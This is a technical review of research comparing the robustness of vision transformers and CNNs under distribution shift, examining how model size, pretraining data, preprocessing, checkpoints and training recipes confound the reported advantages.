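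Naseer and colleagues also reported an mCE of 54.6 for DeiT-S, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50 and 65.3 for a network trained with AugMix. They noted that every model trained with augmentation, whether CNN or transformer, had a lower mCE than every model trained without it. Of these three models, only the ResNet-50 was trained without augmentation.

In further tests, they froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to recognize aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and other new categories. DeiT's outputs worked better than ResNet-50's. These tests measure how useful the learned features are for a new task, whereas a test of robustness to distribution shift uses the same task and no new training images.

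### Larger leads on synthetic shifts than on natural ones

The fourth study covers both kinds of shift with one pair of networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, divided shifts into changes of background, corruption, texture and style. They compared DeiT-S/16 with a BiT based on ResNet-50. The two have 22 and 23 million parameters, and both learned from ImageNet-1K alone. Their abstract puts transformers more than 5 points ahead under most types of shift. The appendix gives these accuracies, measured on a third of each test set, with corruptions at the middle level of severity:

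| Test | Kind of shift | DeiT-S/16 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | synthetic | 55.0% | 35.2% |
| Blur | synthetic | 41.5% | 23.7% |
| Weather effects | synthetic | 57.5% | 45.5% |
| Digital corruptions | synthetic | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| New backgrounds (ImageNet-9) | synthetic | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | synthetic | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet-R | natural | 25.9% | 23.5% |

The transformer, DeiT-S, led by 7 to 20 points on the synthetic sets and by about 2.5 points on the natural one. It was also more accurate on clean images, so even the 2.5-point lead overstates any difference in robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that the two families lost similar amounts of accuracy between photographs and renditions, and wrote that transformers have no competitive edge there.

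They ran a second natural test with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 categories as photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. After training on the photographs, DeiT-S scored 50.6% on clip art, 45.8% on paintings and 39.3% on sketches, and BiT scored 42.2%, 41.1% and 32.6%. DeiT-S's accuracy also fell by over 4 points less than BiT's, on average, between photographs and the other styles. After training on clip art or paintings, the two networks had about equal losses when tested on other styles. Zhang and colleagues suggested that DeiT makes better use of its ImageNet pretraining when the new training images are photographs too. If so, DeiT-S's smaller loss depends on the pretraining images and does not reflect a general ability to cope with a change of style.

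Zhang and colleagues retrained BiT with DeiT's augmentations to find out how much of DeiT's lead came from augmentation. BiT improved by about 4 points on corrupted images, but most of the DeiT models stayed ahead, and they attributed part of the remaining gap to architecture. However, they kept BiT's optimizer and its much shorter training schedule.

Besides ViT-L/32 and ResNet-50x3, the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues contain other pairs with nearly equal clean accuracy. For each pretraining set, this table gives the transformer's accuracy minus that of a ResNet with almost the same clean accuracy, in percentage points:

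| Pretraining data | Pair | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50x3 | −0.1 | +6.0 | +4.0 | +6.3 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16, ResNet-152x4 | −0.2 | +2.7 | −3.2 | −7.2 |

The transformer is ahead on synthetic corruptions in all three pairs. On the natural sets, it clearly leads only with ImageNet-21K pretraining. With JFT-300M it is clearly behind, though the ResNet in that pair is three times its size. The middle row is probably the best evidence in the four studies for a real advantage on natural shifts, because using a ResNet to select test images can't explain the 4-point lead on ImageNet-R. But the advantage depends on the pair. ViT-L/16 and ResNet-152x4 also have similar clean accuracy after ImageNet-21K pretraining (85.1% and 84.8%), yet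 the transformer leads by only 1.0 point on ImageNet-R and trails by 1.9 on ImageNet-A.

This difference is easy to miss in the early papers because they use the word "natural" loosely. Bhojanapalli and colleagues discuss ImageNet-C under the heading of natural corruptions, and Naseer and colleagues apply the same term to noise, blur and pixelation added by software. None of the four papers bases its argument on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

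### The explanations on offer

Paul and Chen, Naseer and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all credited transformers' robustness to self-attention's ability to combine distant parts of an image. They argued that if something hides or distorts one region, the network can draw on the rest. Paul and Chen covered half of each of 1,000 pictures with randomly placed squares. Accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% for ViT-L/16 and from 79% to 52% for BiT. Naseer and colleagues compared a network's final features for a whole picture and for the same picture with half its patches missing. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

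Both experiments show that the transformers coped better with missing regions, but neither isolates attention from the other differences between the networks. Paul and Chen came somewhat closer by testing CNNs with added attention-like modules. An EfficientNetV2 (a compact CNN, here with about 14 million parameters) with such a module scored 7.4% on ImageNet-A and 32.7% on ImageNet-R. A plain ResNet-50 scored 2.1% and 25.3%, and a small ViT trained on ImageNet-1K scored 6.4% and 26.1%. Paul and Chen read this as support for attention, while acknowledging that the training setups differed. But the ViT, which uses attention throughout, scored less than a point above ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, and the EfficientNetV2 beat it on both sets.

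Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs do not depend heavily on long-range attention for ordinary pictures. When they blocked attention between distant patches in trained networks, clean accuracy declined only gradually. They did not repeat the test under distribution shift.

The second explanation is that transformers rely less on texture and more on shape. The evidence comes mainly from pictures like the cat with elephant skin, in which shape and texture belong to different classes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested networks on 1,280 such pictures. Among those trained on ImageNet-1K alone, ViT-B/16 named the shape's class for 38% of the pictures and ResNet-101x1 for 24%. Naseer and colleagues also found a stronger preference for shape in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues reported that DeiT-S's lead over BiT grew as they moved from photographs to paintings, sketches and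 then rough line drawings, which have almost no texture. They also found that narrowing the range of attention in trained DeiT models weakened the preference for shape.

The link from shape to robustness is much weaker. ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-1K named the shape for only 23% of the conflicting pictures, slightly less often than ResNet-50x1. The highest score, 67%, went to a CNN, the ResNet-152x4 pretrained on JFT-300M. Patch size also had a large effect. In all six pairings of otherwise identical ViTs, the one with 32-pixel patches named the shape more often than the one with 16-pixel patches but did worse on ImageNet-A. Naseer and colleagues strengthened the preference for shape by training DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet. The network then based 93% of its correct decisions on shape, but its mCE rose from 54.6 to 84.0. Part of that rise may come from dropping the usual augmentations, which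 was done because they made training on stylized pictures unstable, but a strong preference for shape was not enough to make the transformer robust to corruption.

Paul and Chen offered a third explanation, that ViT is less sensitive to high frequencies, meaning fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. They added wave patterns of different frequencies to 1,000 pictures and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The median error rate was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT, a CNN, therefore showed about three quarters of the improvement from ResNet-50 to ViT. Paul and Chen suggested that BiT's larger pretraining set and extra width might explain its low sensitivity.

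Their results on noise, which contains a lot of high-frequency detail, fit this explanation poorly. At the highest severity, ViT-L/16 beat BiT m-r101x3 by only 3 to 4 points on the three kinds of noise, but by 20 points on glass blur. On all three kinds of noise, ViT-B/16 did worse than the smallest BiT, which has less than a third as many parameters.

Paul and Chen also credited pretraining, and their evidence for it is more direct. Pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R.

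### The claim in 2026

Researchers still repeat the strong version of the claim. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of transformer reliability, cites a 4.3-fold improvement on ImageNet-A, from 6.5% to 28.1%, and attributes it largely to "the shape bias of self-attention". In the same part of the review, Mondal and Jagtap warn in a discussion of adversarial attacks that early claims of robustness often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs. They do not apply this warning to the ImageNet-A figure.

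Other work has also adopted the shape explanation as a premise. *HiPerViT* (2026), a paper on recognizing materials and surfaces, treats it as established that plain ViTs favour contours over fine texture, and counts this as a weakness for its own task. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) predicted from this premise that a ViT would outperform a CNN on small pictures whose texture had been destroyed but whose outlines partly remained. The pictures were made by attacking one CNN, then shown to a ViT and a second CNN. The share of its accuracy on unaltered pictures that the ViT kept was 8 to 11 percentage points smaller than the second CNN's, contrary to the prediction. Using pictures from an attack on another CNN may have given the second CNN an advantage.

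Some recent authors cite the 2021 studies more carefully. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) says only that several studies found the particular ViTs they tested to be more robust, and adds that the advantage can depend strongly on architecture and training recipe.

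## What else differed between the models besides architecture?

A vision transformer may beat a CNN under distribution shift because of its architecture, or because the two networks differ in size, pretraining data, training recipe, input resolution or preprocessing. Two teams testing "ViT-L/16" may have downloaded different weights under that name. The test set can also favour one kind of network, depending on how its makers chose the images. In the early comparisons, most of these differences helped the transformers, though some could help the CNNs.

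### Size

Researchers often match networks by number of parameters, which is a poor guide to how much computation a network does. They usually measure computation in billions of floating-point operations (GFLOPs) per image. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each have about 87 million parameters, because a transformer applies the same weights to every patch. But ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches and ViT-B/32 cuts it into 49, so ViT-B/16 needs 17.6 GFLOPs, compared with 4.4 for ViT-B/32.

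That difference matters under shift. Figures in the appendix of Paul and Chen imply that ViT-B/32 scores 16.3% on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scores 26.7%. A CNN of the same size that scored 20% would look more robust than ViT-B/32 but less robust than ViT-B/16. Matching models by parameter count favours those that do more computation per parameter, and among ViTs these are the ones with smaller patches.

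Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticize the practice for this reason. They argue that someone with limited memory and compute will pick the best network that fits, whatever its parameter count, and that extra parameters sometimes achieve little. BiT-R152x4 has four times as many parameters as BiT-R152x2 (936 million against 232 million), but its clean accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points higher (84.5% against 84.2%). A transformer that matches the larger CNN with far fewer parameters therefore has little advantage over CNNs as a family, since the smaller CNN is nearly as accurate.

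They also tried two theoretical measures of a network's capacity, but neither worked across model families. One of them, the path-norm, is computed by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. It was 71.9 for BiT-R50x1 and −0.44 for the much larger ViT-L/16. For Swin-B, it was 0.04 with ImageNet-21K pretraining and −315 without it, although the architecture was the same. No single number seems to be enough to match a CNN and a transformer in size, so a fair comparison should at least report both parameters and FLOPs.

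Some comparisons also used models of very different sizes. ViT-L/16 has about 12 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, the baseline in several of Paul and Chen's tests, so a lead over that baseline could come from size alone.

### Pretraining data and recipe

If one model is pretrained on more data than another, its architecture can falsely appear much more robust, even after correcting for clean accuracy. Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The extra data raised its clean accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 83.7% to 85.5%, but raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 62.5% on ImageNet-R and from 38.3% to 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. Swin-B gained even more on both of these test sets.

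The pretrained Swin-B scores 8.1 points higher on ImageNet-R and 7.2 higher on ImageNet-Sketch than the ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, though its clean accuracy is only about a point higher. When both models are trained on the same data, Swin-B scores lower than ConvNeXt-B on both sets. Pinto and colleagues criticize a 2021 comparison by Morrison and colleagues for a similar mismatch, in which the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the CNNs were trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K.

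The transformers usually also had the advantage of longer training and heavier data augmentation. The augmentation matters most on synthetic tests, because changing colours or hiding parts of training images resembles some of the corruptions in those tests.

Training both networks with the same recipe can reverse the bias if the recipe suits only the CNN. Pinto and colleagues object to a comparison that cut DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed augmentations, because DeiT then performed well below its best. They kept each network's standard recipe instead. That shows which available network does best, but not whether architecture is the reason.

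### Resolution and preprocessing

Before a network receives a picture, software resizes it, often crops it, and normalizes the pixel values. The standard ImageNet procedure scales the picture to 256×256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224, which discards 23% of the area. Some networks expect larger inputs, which have finer detail. For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, increasing the input from 224×224 to 384×384 also increases the number of patches from 196 to 576.

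Input resolution affects accuracy much more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. When Pinto and colleagues replaced ViT-L/16 with a version fine-tuned at 384×384, clean accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 46.4% to 63.1%. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and did not improve on ImageNet-Sketch. ConvNeXt-B gained 10.6 points on ImageNet-A and less than 2 on each of the other two. If a study ran its transformer at 384×384 and its CNN at 224×224, the transformer could therefore gain more than 10 points on ImageNet-A from resolution alone.

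Image resolution was known to affect the robustness of CNNs before most of the transformer comparisons. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that in some cases, changing the preprocessing resolution alone greatly reduces robustness problems.

BiT is especially sensitive to input size because it was designed for large images. Kolesnikov and colleagues resized test images to a fixed size without cropping them. For BiT-R101x3, the PyTorch Image Models library (timm) lists an input size of 448×448 in its *Model card for resnetv2_101x3_bit.goog_in21k_ft_in1k*. Hugging Face's *Big Transfer*, an older copy of the documentation, lists 480×480. At either size, BiT normally receives at least four times as many pixels as a network running at 224×224.

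For their main results, Pinto and colleagues gave every network the standard 224×224 crop, because choosing the preprocessing separately for each model could amount to tuning it on the test set. This precaution is sensible in general, but here it put the BiT models at a disadvantage. Each of them lost about 6 points of clean accuracy compared with its recommended preprocessing, whereas no ViT, Swin or ConvNeXt changed by more than 0.2 points.

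Their appendix repeats the tests with the preprocessing that timm recommends for each model:

| Test set | BiT-R101x3, common preprocessing | BiT-R101x3, recommended | ViT-L/16, recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (clean) | 78.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 27.1% | 53.1% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.0% | 50.1% | 61.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.2% | 36.3% | 46.2% |

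BiT nearly doubles its score on ImageNet-A with the recommended preprocessing. Part of the gain plausibly comes from the crop. Paul and Chen note that the object is off-centre in many ImageNet-A pictures, so a central crop may cut off part of the object.

The models in the last two columns can also be compared at matched accuracy, since their clean accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. BiT leads by 6.8 points on ImageNet-A, the two are almost level on ImageNetV2, and ViT leads by about 10 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 12 on ImageNet-R. Poor preprocessing therefore explains ViT's lead over BiT on ImageNet-A, but not its leads on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Those could still come from the two models' different training recipes.

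Pinto and colleagues wrote that preprocessing dramatically changed only BiT's results and did not change their conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. But BiT was the main CNN in Paul and Chen's comparison, so its sensitivity to preprocessing matters more for the 2021 claims than the other models' stability.

### Released checkpoints

Most researchers download checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's weights, instead of training large networks themselves. A name like "ViT-B/16" specifies the architecture but not how the weights were trained, and developers sometimes release improved weights under the old name.

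ViT-B/16 shows how much this can matter. Paul and Chen list 84.0% clean accuracy for the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a figure from the original ViT paper. Pinto and colleagues also describe their models as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but their ViT-B/16 reaches only 78.0%. Preprocessing can't explain the gap, because the recommended settings give 77.9%, and even the 384×384 version reaches only 79.4%. The checkpoint also scores just 18% on ImageNet-Sketch, below the smallest BiT, so using it to represent transformers would understate their performance.

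The bias can therefore go in either direction, and a reader can't correct for it unless the paper identifies the exact file, not just the architecture and pretraining set.

### How ImageNet-A favours networks unlike ResNet-50

ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so ResNet-50 scores near zero on it whatever its real ability. Suppose, for example, that two networks each classify 7,000 of 10,000 photographs correctly, and that both get 2,400 of the same photographs wrong. If a researcher keeps only the 3,000 photographs that network A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. Keeping B's errors instead reverses the scores, so the choice of filter alone determines which of these equally accurate networks looks more robust.

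ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, which also lowers the accuracy of any network that makes many of the same mistakes. BiT is an enlarged ResNet, so it probably shares more of those mistakes than a ViT does. If so, ImageNet-A favours the ViT even when ResNet-50 isn't in the comparison.

The filter also changes the usual relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues found a "knee" in ImageNet-A accuracy at ResNet-50's clean accuracy, and had to fit separate lines on either side of it. Networks below that point score close to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 classes. Above it, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

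Any comparison with ResNet-50 therefore starts at the worst point on the curve. A network with no effective robustness that is 3 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of the same classes should still lead it by about 24 points on ImageNet-A, but by only about 3 or 4 points on ImageNetV2. Someone who expected the same lead on both sets would attribute about 20 points to robustness that actually come from the network's higher clean accuracy.

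Ratios exaggerate the difference further because ResNet-50's score is so close to zero. Paul and Chen report 6.4% for a small ViT, which is three times ResNet-50's 2.1% but only 4.3 points higher. At the rate that Taori and colleagues found, a difference of about half a point in clean accuracy would account for those 4.3 points.

The steep rise above the knee is not specific to transformers. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, the standard models more accurate than ResNet-50, all of which predate ViT, also improved quickly on ImageNet-A. They cite a similar case in language processing: Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning whose makers had also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues took this as further evidence that such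 filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models.

Pinto and colleagues argue that ImageNet-A's filtered images are much easier for a ResNet-like network to classify under different preprocessing. BiT-R50x1 has the same basic layout as ResNet-50, and in their table its ImageNet-A accuracy rises from 11.0% with the common crop to 26.9% with the recommended settings, ahead of their ViT-B/16 at 23.3%. Their text gives the improved figure as 38.98%, but in the table that number is the network's score on ImageNet-R. The smaller gain still supports their point.

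### One comparison, measured again

All of these problems come together in the best-known number from the 2021 studies, ViT-L/16's 4.3-fold lead over BiT on ImageNet-A. The table shows how the lead changes with the measurement:

| Measurement | ViT-L/16 | BiT | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul and Chen, as published | 28.1% | about 6.5% | 4.3 |
| Paul and Chen, with BiT-R101x3 | 28.1% | 10.4% | 2.7 |
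| Pinto and colleagues, common preprocessing | 47.1% | 27.1% | 1.7 |
| Pinto and colleagues, recommended preprocessing | 46.4% | 53.1% | 0.9 |
| Pinto and colleagues, ViT fine-tuned at 384×384 | 63.1% | 53.1% | 1.2 |

The published ratio is consistent with a comparison against the smaller BiT-R101x1, but the other four rows all use BiT-R101x3, the usual counterpart to ViT-L/16. Paul and Chen's appendix implies a score of 10.4% for BiT-R101x3, and using that score reduces the ratio to 2.7.

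The fall from 1.7 to 0.9 has the clearest cause, because Pinto and colleagues kept the same weights and changed only the preprocessing. ViT-L/16's score changed by less than a point, while BiT's rose by 26 points.

The fall from 2.7 to 1.7 is harder to explain, because both networks scored much higher in the later study. The two teams appear to have used the same BiT weights. According to Hugging Face, timm's BiT-R101x3 is the checkpoint that Google released. On ImageNet-9, the test with swapped backgrounds, the two teams report the same BiT accuracy on the original pictures (94.32%) and on same-class backgrounds (81.19%), and their figures for random backgrounds differ by 0.05 points. This agreement would be very unlikely with different weights.

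For ViT-L/16, Paul and Chen report 88.5% on same-class backgrounds and 81.7% on random ones, while Pinto and colleagues report 94.1% and 90.1%. The weights, the input size, or both must have differed. By June 2021, Google Research's documentation for its ViT models included a separate notebook for AugReg, a project that trained ViTs with stronger augmentation and regularization. Pinto and colleagues may have tested one of the newer AugReg checkpoints, but they name only the timm library, not the file.

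Paul and Chen do not state the input size for their ImageNet-A test. The overview page of their code repository refers readers to notebooks for each test set but specifies neither checkpoint nor resolution. In their test with partly covered pictures, BiT-R101x3 scored 79% before they covered anything, although its listed accuracy is 84.7%. Sampling error on 1,000 pictures is a little over one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 79% is close to the 78.2% that Pinto and colleagues measured with the 224×224 crop, which suggests that Paul and Chen also ran BiT well below its intended resolution.

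Paul and Chen may have given their transformer larger images than their CNN. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who resized images to 384×384 for most models, also obtained 28.1% for ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-A. The two teams' scores agree to within 0.03 points for all four ViTs that both tested after ImageNet-21K pretraining. The matching scores suggest that Paul and Chen compared a transformer at 384×384 with a CNN at about 224×224. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' test, the corresponding ResNet-101x3 scored 25.0%, so the transformer scored only 1.1 times as high.

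BiT-R101x3 scored 10.4% in one study and 27.1% in the other, which is odd if both teams ran the same BiT weights at a similar resolution. The teams may have scored the models differently. Researchers can take a model's top prediction from all 1,000 ImageNet classes or from only the 200 in ImageNet-A, and the smaller set raises the score by ruling out many wrong answers. This is only a guess, but it would also explain part of ViT-L/16's rise from 28.1% to 47.1%.

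The ratio of 0.9 comes from a comparison that favours the CNN. Pinto and colleagues describe their BiT checkpoints as fine-tuned at 224×224, but timm's model card lists an input size of 448×448. At 448×448, BiT-R101x3 performs about 280 billion multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition each) per image. If ViT-L/16's published FLOP count follows the common habit of counting each such pair as one operation, it performs about 61 billion at 224×224, so BiT does more than four times as much computation. With the common 224×224 crop, the two do similar amounts, but BiT is running at a resolution that doesn't suit it.

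The version of ViT-L/16 fine-tuned at 384×384 is a fairer comparison for BiT. It leads BiT by 10 points on ImageNet-A, but its clean accuracy is also higher, at 85.8% against 84.2%. Between BiT-R50x1 and BiT-R101x3, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with roughly 6 more points on ImageNet-A. At that rate, a 1.6-point advantage in clean accuracy would come with a lead of about 10 points, which is what Pinto and colleagues measured. The ImageNet-A results for this pair are therefore not good evidence that the transformer is more robust than a CNN of equal clean accuracy.

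## What happens when the training recipe is matched?

Researchers can separate the effects of architecture and training recipe by training both kinds of network themselves instead of downloading checkpoints. Two teams did this and reached opposite conclusions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that transformers remained clearly more robust under distribution shift. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, ranked CNNs first. Both teams described their comparison as fair, but they matched different things.

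### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S at equal accuracy

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and the similarly sized ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs each. ResNet-50 got the usual CNN recipe of SGD, a learning rate (the size of each weight update) cut to a tenth at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularization except weight decay. DeiT-S got AdamW, a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. The team left out random erasing, stochastic depth and one other part of DeiT's usual recipe because too much regularization can harm a short run. ResNet-50 reached 76.9% clean accuracy and DeiT-S 76.8%, so the two can be compared directly under shift.

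The researchers then moved ResNet-50's recipe toward DeiT's one step at a time:

| Network and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, stepped schedule | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4% | 3.3% | 56.9 | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4% | 3.1% | 59.3 | 8.1% |
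| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 6.3% | 56.3 | 7.1% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 6.1% | 55.1 | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, all three | 76.4% | 5.5% | 54.0 | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |

The ImageNet-C figures that Bai and colleagues label mCE are probably plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's. Their 57.9 is far below the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for ResNet-50, but close to the average error of 58.4% implied by Taori and colleagues' results for the same network. Comparisons within the table are unaffected.

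Bai and colleagues found that the cosine schedule helped ResNet-50 slightly and AdamW hurt it, so they went back to SGD. Augmentation had the largest effect. RandAugment with Mixup almost doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A, and they chose this version as their best ResNet-50. DeiT-S still led it by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The better recipe removed about a third of DeiT-S's original lead on ImageNet-A and more than half of its lead on the other two tests, which are synthetic.

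This "best" ResNet-50 is 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, so the two no longer match. The version trained with RandAugment and CutMix is a better check because its clean accuracy, 76.7%, is closer to DeiT-S's. It scores 6.3% on ImageNet-A, 5.9 points below DeiT-S, so higher clean accuracy does not explain DeiT-S's lead there. The team chose the best recipe by its scores on the shifted test sets, which should favour ResNet-50, but they tried only a few combinations.

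Another experiment in the same study shows that the training recipe can account for all of a transformer's lead. Bai and colleagues pasted small textured patches, chosen to cause errors, onto images. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly, and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, whose pasted rectangles resemble these patches, raised its score to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment raised it to 52.4%. None of the recipes they tried closed ResNet-50's gap with DeiT-S under distribution shift.

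Of the three shifted test sets, only ImageNet-A consists of unedited images. Those images were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, which puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage in the comparison with DeiT-S. DeiT-S's lead on natural images therefore comes only from the test most likely to exaggerate it.

### Longer training and larger ResNets

Transformers usually train for longer than 100 epochs, and Pinto and colleagues objected to this study's shortened DeiT recipe. Their objection matters to someone choosing a network for practical use, but it cannot explain why DeiT-S came out ahead, since the shortened training should make transformers look worse than they are.

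Bai and colleagues also ran a longer version, training both families for 300 epochs with DeiT's default recipe. DeiT-S rose to 79.9%, about the accuracy first published for it, and ResNet-50 to only 78.1%. The team considered that pair unfair and compared the transformers with larger ResNets instead:

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
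| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 27.9% | 38.0 | 17.9% |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 23.8% | 40.8 | 13.6% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3 | 9.5% |

On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S leads ResNet-101 by 1.6 points and DeiT-B leads ResNet-200 by 4.1. Each transformer is 0.3 points less accurate on clean images than the ResNet it is compared with, so the leads would be slightly larger at equal clean accuracy. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, each extra point of clean accuracy came with about 4 more points on ImageNet-A, and from ResNet-101 to ResNet-200 with about 3. At those rates, the leads would be roughly 3 and 5 points.

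Bai and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are "truly much more robust" in this setting is too strong for the natural images. A score near 18% on 7,500 photographs has a standard error of almost half a point from sampling alone, and repeating the training run could move the score further. The lead of DeiT-S over ResNet-101 is therefore modest, even after the adjustment, though DeiT-S achieves it with half as many parameters.

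The 100-epoch runs gave similar results at other model sizes. A reduced DeiT with 10 million parameters was clearly more robust than ResNet-18, which has 12 million. DeiT-S also beat a ResNet-101 trained with the same recipe, by 3.4 points on ImageNet-A and less than 1.5 points on each synthetic test.

### Distillation and a hybrid network

Bai and colleagues used two further experiments to argue that the advantage comes from the architecture. The first was distillation, in which a student network is trained to match the output probabilities of an already trained teacher network. If DeiT-S owed its robustness to something that training can pass on, a ResNet-50 student with DeiT-S as its teacher might also become more robust.

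ResNet-50 gained little robustness from training with DeiT-S as its teacher. It scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 4.5% for the same recipe without a teacher. When the roles were reversed, DeiT-S scored 10.9%, close to its usual 12.2%. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.2% and 76.8%. On the two synthetic tests, each student also scored closer to its own architecture's usual result than to its teacher's.

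This is decent evidence that the training targets don't cause the difference. But a student learns only from the teacher's outputs on training images, so it has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to unusual ones. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in their first layer, normalization and activation functions too.

In the second experiment, the team fed the output of ResNet-18's convolutional stages into the reduced DeiT and trained the resulting hybrid, which had about 21 million parameters, with DeiT's recipe. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than DeiT-S. If this was the ResNet-50 they had already trained with DeiT's recipe, the hybrid closed only about a seventh of the gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and half of it on Stylized-ImageNet. Adding transformer blocks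 helped, but most of DeiT-S's advantage on the natural images of ImageNet-A disappeared when convolutions handled the early layers.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a "self-attention-like" architecture is the key to robustness under shift. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) later contested this with CNNs that have no attention.

### One light recipe for 49 architectures

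Tang and colleagues tested far more networks. Their benchmark, RobustART, covers 49 CNN, transformer and MLP-Mixer architectures from 15 families. MLP-Mixers use fully connected layers instead of attention to mix information between patches. Every network trained for 100 epochs with random crops, mirroring, colour changes and label smoothing, but without Mixup, CutMix or RandAugment. The optimizer differed, with CNNs using SGD and transformers using AdamW because they would have failed to train with SGD.

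The team deliberately left out heavy augmentation, arguing that it changes robustness and that earlier studies had used it to train ViTs but not CNNs. They concluded that, under their own recipe, CNNs are more robust to "natural noises" than transformers of comparable size.

That category consists of four test sets, and two of them, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, are synthetic. CNNs take all of the top five places on both. On the two sets of unedited photographs, the order is different:

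| Test set | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (clean) | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 | **Swin-B** |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | RepVGG-B3 |
| ImageNet-A | **Swin-B** | ResNeXt-101 | **Swin-S** | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 |
| ImageNet-O | ResNeXt-101 | **Swin-B** | **Swin-T** | **ViTAE-S** | **Swin-S** |

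Transformers are in bold. One ranks first on ImageNet-A, and they hold four of the top five places on ImageNet-O, which contains objects from unfamiliar classes. Tang and colleagues say that Swin behaves more like a CNN than like other transformers, perhaps because of its local windows and shrinking grids. Even so, the general ranking of CNNs above transformers depends heavily on images altered by software.

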